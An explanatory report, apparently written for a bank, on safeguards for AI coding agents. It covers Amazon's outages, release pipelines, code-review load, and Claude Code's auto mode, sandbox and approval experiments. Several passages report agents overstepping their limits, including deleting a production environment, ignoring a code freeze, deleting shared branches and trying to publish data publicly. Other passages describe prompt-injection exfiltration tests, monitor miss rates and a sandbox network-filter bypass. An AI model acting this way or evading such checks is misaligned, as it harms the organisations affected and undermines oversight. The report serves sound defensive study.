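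Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague reviews only the request for access, they might approve a week of it, and nobody would review a deletion made on day three. A colleague who reviews each change could stop the deletion, but only if they know the change would cause it. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Kiro used CloudFormation, an AWS tool for managing cloud resources, to tear down the environment and replace it. CloudFormation can list the resources a change would delete before the change is made, and the bank should put this list at the top of every review request.

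Quinn also objects that peer review requires the people Amazon has been laying off. The company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and January 2026. Without enough reviewers, the review rule will become a formality, but it is hard to tell how many reviewers Amazon lost because the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers.

### The March 2026 retail outages

Amazon's shopping site also had outages in March 2026, which were separate from the Cost Explorer incident and did not involve AWS. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four high-severity incidents in a single week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the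 reference before the meeting due to discuss it.

The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon then published a correction saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless presents the senior reviews as fact, and other organisations should not copy the rule in the belief that Amazon tested it.

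NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reports that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get each change reviewed by two people, record it in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that applies Amazon's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, described these as temporary practices that would introduce "controlled friction".

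Amazon's denial and the reports of the reset can both be accurate. The company denied adding approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools, while the reset, as reported, covered changes to the most critical systems regardless of how engineers wrote them. This design is more sensible because a fault in a payment system does the same harm whether or not AI helped write it, and a rule that applied only to AI-assisted changes would encourage engineers to hide their use of AI.

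The reported losses also favour a general rule:

| Outage | Reported cause | Reported lost orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Partly Amazon's AI assistant Q | 120,000 |
| 5 March | A production change that bypassed the formal documentation and approval process | 6.3 million |

If these figures are right, Amazon lost more than 50 times as many orders in the outage with no reported link to AI as in the AI-related one. Amazon already had an approval process, but someone could release a change without going through it. In its correction, Amazon admits something similar about the AI-related incident, saying its systems let one team's error have a "broader impact than it should have".

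### A release path for AI-written code

The bank can prevent such shortcuts by setting its production system to accept changes only from a single release system. Neither the coding agent nor an ordinary developer would have credentials to change production directly, so every change would go through the same stages.

1. **Automated tests** run the new code and compare the results with the expected ones. For example, a transfer of £50 should take £50 from one account and add it to another. The agent may add tests, but it must not be able to weaken or delete the existing ones, since that would be an easy way to pass.
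2. **Security scans** look for known kinds of flaw, for passwords left in the code and for outside components with known vulnerabilities.
3. **Independent review** means that someone other than the developer who gave the agent its task reads the change. That developer may already have accepted the agent's explanation of it.
4. **Gradual release** exposes a small share of customers to the new version first, as Microsoft's phased rollout does with sign-in rules.
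5. **Rollback** returns everyone to the old version if errors increase.

Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments an hour and a new version makes 2% of them fail. If the bank used it for every payment, 2,000 would fail in the first hour. If it used the new version for only 1% of payments, 20 would fail, and the release system could switch back automatically.

Gradual release is worse at catching rare faults. A fault that affects one payment in 10,000 would cause about one failure every ten hours at the 1% stage, so an hour-long trial would probably miss it. Once everyone had the new version, ten payments an hour would fail. The bank should keep monitoring after the full release and extend the early stages for code that moves money.

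Rollback works well for code but much less well for data. If the new version has deleted a column of customers' addresses, restoring the old version will not bring them back. A safer method is to add the new column first, keep both for a few weeks, and delete the old one in a separate release once nothing uses it. The bank should treat that deletion as a high-risk change even if it is only one line of code.

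The release path also has to cover infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks and databases that the code runs on. Testing Cost Explorer's code would not have prevented an outage caused by deleting its environment. The bank can make such a deletion gradually only if it runs several copies of the environment and changes one at a time.

### How many defects AI-written code contains

Human code has plenty of defects too, so the best research compares AI-written code with it. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) analysed more than 500,000 Python and Java samples. The AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive. The human code had more problems that would make it hard to maintain, but the AI-written code had more high-risk security vulnerabilities, which matter a great deal to a bank.

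Isolated samples show little about what happens to a whole project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but the advantage soon faded. Warnings from software that checks code for likely faults rose by about 30% and stayed higher, and the code became more complex. The researchers found that these problems later slowed the projects down. However, a warning is not always a real defect, and code in volunteer projects is often reviewed less strictly than code at a bank.

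Automated tests miss some problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026, it estimated that the maintainers would reject roughly half of them. Some objections were about style rather than faults, but the result is a good reason to have a reviewer check changes that pass the tests.

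All three studies used older models. Today's agents probably make fewer mistakes per change, but they also make far more changes. If an agent halves the defect rate but triples the number of changes, the bank ends up with 50% more defects.

### The workload of code review

Agents have made code much quicker to write, but people still read it at about the same speed. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in early 2026 that agents wrote about half of the company's code, according to The Stack. NDTV reports that AI allowed Amazon's engineers to release more code, which caused problems for traditional review.

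Experienced developers seem to bear most of the burden of code review. Feiyang Xu and colleagues studied open-source projects after the introduction of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and reported in 2025 that productivity rose mainly among less experienced contributors. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. In the period studied, Copilot mostly suggested code as people typed, so agents that write whole features could add considerably more to reviewers' work.

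Suppose one of the bank's teams makes 40 changes a week and each takes half an hour to review, for a total of 20 hours. If agents raise the number of changes to 120, reviewing them takes 60 hours. If the bank also copies Amazon's reported two-person rule for every change, it takes 120 hours, the full working week of about three engineers. Reviewers would then probably spend ten minutes on each change and approve most of them.

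The bank would do better to save the second reviewer for its most critical systems, as Amazon reportedly did:

| Type of change | Changes per week | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, logins, deletion of data | 15 | Two people | 15 |
| Other customer-facing systems | 45 | One person | 22.5 |
| Internal pages and reports | 60 | Tests, and one person for 1 change in 10 | 3 |
| Total | 120 | | 40.5 |

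This is still twice as much reviewing as before the agents were introduced, and it depends on sorting the changes correctly. Ordinary software should sort them by the files and systems they touch, because an agent might describe a change to the login system as a minor tidy-up.

A second AI model could read every change before a person does. Treadwell wrote that Amazon would invest in "deterministic and agentic safeguards", meaning fixed rules and AI agents. An AI reviewer is cheap and isn't affected by fatigue, but it may miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code. The bank could use one to find problems for the author to fix, but require a person's approval for anything in the top two rows.

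The bank can also stop rewarding people for producing more code than their colleagues can read. Amazon's leaders had set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI tools every week. In October 2026, the company published a memo to its engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, with an introduction by Terkowitz (2026). The memo calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes "deeply flawed", warns that treating them as targets could increase costs and complexity, and recommends judging engineers by long-term results. Amazon has not given up on the measures, however. The memo also says that they correlate well with the results that matter, and that Amazon expects this to continue for some time.

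## Claude Code and the test of human approval

Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. This safeguard works only if the person asked would refuse a dangerous request. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that tested this with its coding agent, Claude Code. About six in seven testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Claude Code now relies mainly on a second AI model to check its actions, although users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

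### Three ways to control the agent

Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, where it can edit files, use the network and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A company can limit any damage this causes in three main ways.

In manual mode, Claude Code can read files freely but asks before most actions that change a file, run a command or reach the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says this was the original design, and that it suited developers because they can usually tell what a command does. But approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

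A sandbox restricts what the agent's commands can reach. By default, commands can change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. The operating system enforces the file limits, and separate software controls network access. Commands can then run without approval, because the sandbox limits the effects of even a badly chosen one.

In auto mode, which Anthropic announced in March 2026, a second model checks actions in place of the user. It blocks those it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest run.

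Suppose the bank's coding agent tries to delete the customer database. In manual mode, the developer has to notice what the command would do. In auto mode, the second model has to flag the deletion as something the developer never asked for. In a sandbox with no connection to the database, the command fails even if nobody notices it.

### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

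1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user has allowed in advance with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files in the project's folder also run at once, because developers can inspect and undo them with version control, software that records each change.
3. Everything else goes to the second model, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

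The second model checks an action in up to two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the model reconsiders the same material, reasoning step by step, and may then allow the action. Most actions pass the first stage, so auto mode rarely uses the slower second one.

The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't affect the check, and a prompt injection on a web page doesn't reach the second model directly. A separate scan looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads. The limited input also leaves the second model without useful context. If the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the second model can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

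The user must have authorised the action itself, not just the goal behind it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent retry and doesn't stop the work.

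Developers can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've reviewed this". The second model treats these as reasons to block an action, but Anthropic's *permission modes* warns that a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee. The bank should use a deny rule to enforce a code freeze like the one Replit's agent ignored.

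### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. The full check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, so the second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms.

The second stage also let through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of them, and the full check missed 17%, or about nine. The full check also missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out.

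With only 52 cases in the sample, nine misses are compatible with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the second model might also find harder to spot. The rates have probably changed since March, because the check ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then and now normally runs on Sonnet 5.

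In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, if a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the model could treat the request as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no solution whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

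Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully examined each action. The August experiment measured how carefully people examine those actions.

### The August 2026 experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring.

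Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same however long the session was. Fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, because testers missed about five in six even early on. Many testers were probably never reading the prompts closely.

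Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose the bank used auto mode and also had a developer approve every command that auto mode allowed. If the developer did as well as these testers, the two together would catch:

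(937 + 6) / 1,053 = 89.6%

Auto mode alone catches 89.0%, so the developer adds little more than half a percentage point.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. At their overall rate, they would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the model seem to have been harder for people to catch as well, which makes people a weaker backup.

### What the arrangements would cost the bank

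Suppose the bank's coding agent takes 10,000 actions that need checking, and 20 of them are dangerous. The table below is only illustrative, because it combines rates from different tests. It uses the August catch rates for people and auto mode, and auto mode's March false positive rate.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Actions left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
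| A developer approves every action | 17.3 | Not known | 10,000 |
| Auto mode alone | 2.2 | 40 | 58 at most |
| Auto mode, then a developer approves what it allows | 2.1 | At least 40 | At least 9,942 |

At the March rate, auto mode alone would miss 3.4 dangerous actions instead of 2.2. The 58 actions are all those it blocks, about 18 dangerous and 40 harmless. Most would never reach a person, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed.

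In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people supervising a simulated assistant took about eight seconds per decision when they approved each action. At that speed, the bank would spend almost 22 hours on the 9,942 extra approvals in the last row and catch about 0.11 more dangerous actions, which is roughly 190 hours for each additional one.

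That could still be worth paying if a dangerous action might cost the bank £500,000. But the bank could use the same 22 hours to examine about 260 actions for five minutes each. If it chose those that could do the most damage, it would probably get much more protection for its money.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the stronger claim that sending more actions to a person for approval can make an agent less safe. Each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so a long run of minor requests leaves less for the serious ones. This result comes from a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, not from an experiment with people, but the fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with it.

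The bank might instead ask a developer about only the 58 actions that auto mode blocks. Nearly a third of them would be dangerous in this example, which should keep the developer alert. But if only two of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, about 40 of the 42 blocked actions would be false alarms, and the developer might get used to overruling the model.

In one version of Yan's experiment, a model passed all seven of the assistant's unauthorised actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. Blocking the action first, as auto mode does, avoids relying on the person's attention at that moment.

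But blocking has its own risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal, and that path may be no better. In one incident at Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode caught that attempt, but a less obvious alternative might have got through.

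### How far the experiment applies elsewhere

Anthropic paid for the experiment. It also sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let the tool run for hours without interruption. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the share of harmless commands that testers refused, so outsiders can't judge how hard the task was or how cautious the testers were in general.

The setting was also artificial, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. An engineer who could take down the bank's payments would probably read a prompt more carefully. The dangerous command also replaced a routine one, so it may have had little to do with the task. That would make it easier to catch for a model that compares each action with the user's request. Real overreach is often harder to recognise because it looks like a reasonable next step.

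The decline over a session may partly reflect differences between testers. Those who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the timing of the dangerous prompt, which would affect how much these differences matter.

People have done much better in other experiments. Participants in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* refused 45% of unsafe requests even with a conventional prompt. In Yan's study of 113 people who did not work in software, those asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assistant's task, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

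Yan's participants had an easier job than a developer in a long coding session, who sees hundreds of technical commands, almost all of them harmless. The participants read plain-language descriptions and made only 18 decisions, seven of them about unauthorised actions. They had also just answered questions about how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. For long coding sessions, 13.6% is probably a better estimate than 59.6%, but it would be a poor estimate for an approver who receives two well-explained requests a week.

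How well auto mode works also depends on the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it in April on requests that were deliberately ambiguous about how much the agent should change. Auto mode missed most of the dangerous actions and blocked far more harmless ones than in Anthropic's test on ordinary work. One reason it missed dangerous actions was that agents could often get the same effect by editing a project file, which auto mode allowed without a check. Anthropic has since documented a list of protected files, and edits to those go to the second model.

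The researchers attribute the gap to the different tasks and do not consider the two results contradictory. But the bank's developers will sometimes give vague instructions, so the bank should not assume that auto mode will catch 89% of dangerous actions in its own systems.

Anthropic also reports data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because a model graded the harm, the data came only from users who had agreed to share it, and people may choose manual mode for riskier work.

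Anthropic also commissioned tests of deliberate attacks. The safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past auto mode, and Anthropic used them to strengthen the check. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. In tests by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even without auto mode or other added safeguards, so the models themselves account for most of the resistance.

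In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running its tests. If the download tool is malicious, it could steal data through a command that looks like ordinary set-up.

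### Why people reject plans but approve commands

According to Anthropic's August figures, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. In the bank's example, 9,980 of the 10,000 actions are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. The experiment is better evidence because it shows how people respond to actions they should reject.

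In plan mode, Claude Code studies the project and proposes what to do before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual requests.

One likely reason is that plans are easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while a plan gives the reader more information. The effects of even a short command can be hard to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

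Plans also arrive less often than permission prompts, and at a better moment. A developer who has just described a task is still thinking about it and expects to discuss the approach. A permission prompt interrupts other work, and approving it is the quickest way to get back.

Many developers presumably reject a plan because they want a different design, and one of the choices on the screen is to keep planning, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch danger. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans contained anything harmful.

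Approving a plan can't replace a check on each action either, because the agent may change course halfway through. An engineer might well have objected if Kiro's plan had included deleting and recreating the environment, but the plan would not have mentioned the deletion if Kiro had chosen it only after another repair failed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests combining plan approval with checks on actions. The agent would confirm the goal and scope at the start, and different rules would then apply to low-risk, risky and forbidden actions.

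### How users get around the prompts

Many people don't answer the prompts at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python to run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had bypassed the prompts entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

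These workarounds contribute to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information (some cases involved both). Users accept the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session.

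A tool that learned from users' past approvals would make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, so it doesn't show that the user wants the same answer in future.

Yan had a third group set their own rules in advance, when no requests were interrupting them. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until later. When the requests came, they approved two-thirds of the unauthorised ones. This group blocked about 40% of unauthorised actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that had to approve or reject each action.

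Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. These interruptions can keep a long task on course, but they don't protect against a mistake as fast as the PocketOS deletion.

The workarounds strengthen the case for auto mode, because many users would realistically have no check at all without it, and almost any check is better than none. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were making its engineers more likely to bypass the checks entirely. While auto mode is on, Claude Code also suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

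### What a sandbox saves and costs

Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Unlike auto mode, the sandbox doesn't depend on a model to detect danger.

In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's login keys for Amazon's cloud and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A check based on the user's wishes is little help here, because the instruction came from the user. A sandbox that keeps the keys out of reach or blocks the outside address would still stop the theft.

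The file and network limits have to work together. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands can by default read almost every file on the computer but can change only those in the project's folder. If the network were open, the agent could send out any file it could read. If it could change files anywhere, it might be able to alter system settings and open the network itself.

A sandbox also takes work to set up and maintain. On Linux, a company has to install extra software, and some versions of Linux need a further security setting. Docker, a popular tool for running programs in containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox. The company must also keep a list of approved internet addresses and allow changes to folders that particular tools need to modify. Adding addresses weakens the sandbox's protection, but if the list is too short, developers get more prompts or move tools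 outside the sandbox.

Approving a network address can allow more than a company intended. Anthropic discovered this with Claude Cowork, its assistant for general office work, which runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The machine could connect to Anthropic's servers because the product needed them. A security researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on the same servers. The network filter allowed the uploads because it checked only their destination. Anthropic fixed this by also checking whose account each request used.

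If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. The bank should change this setting so that the commands fail instead. The agent can also ask to run a command outside the sandbox, which brings back the problem of the tired approver, but administrators can turn this option off.

The built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude Code's own file-editing tools or its connections to other services. Anthropic's *sandbox environments* therefore describes it as insufficient by itself for an agent that runs unattended. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine gives broader protection, but it can prevent a company's own security software from monitoring what the agent does, as Anthropic's customers found with Cowork.

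Even a perfect sandbox can't protect what an agent has to access for its task. If a bank asks an agent to repair its customer database, it has to give the agent access to that database, and the sandbox then offers little protection against a wrong command.

### When people should still approve actions

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice covers a small number of actions that a company can identify in advance, unlike the habitual approval prompts tested in an experiment in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands.

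The bank could combine the methods. Its coding agent would normally work in a sandbox without production access, and auto mode would check actions that the sandbox can't contain. Ordinary software would hold every change to production until a person approved it, even if auto mode had not flagged it. That approval would be separate from the code review before release, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* also recommends. A reviewer would not know from the finished code whether the agent had sent a password to an outside service while writing it.

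The approver should get few requests, and each one should show the likely effects as well as the command. "This will delete 40,000 customer records, and the last backup is 15 hours old" is much harder to approve by habit than a line of code. The approver should also have time set aside for the decision, so that refusing doesn't delay their own work.

The bank should also test its approvers with planted requests that have no effect even if approved, much as it would test its recruiters. If the approvers let most of these through, the bank should take away the agent's production access until a better safeguard is in place.
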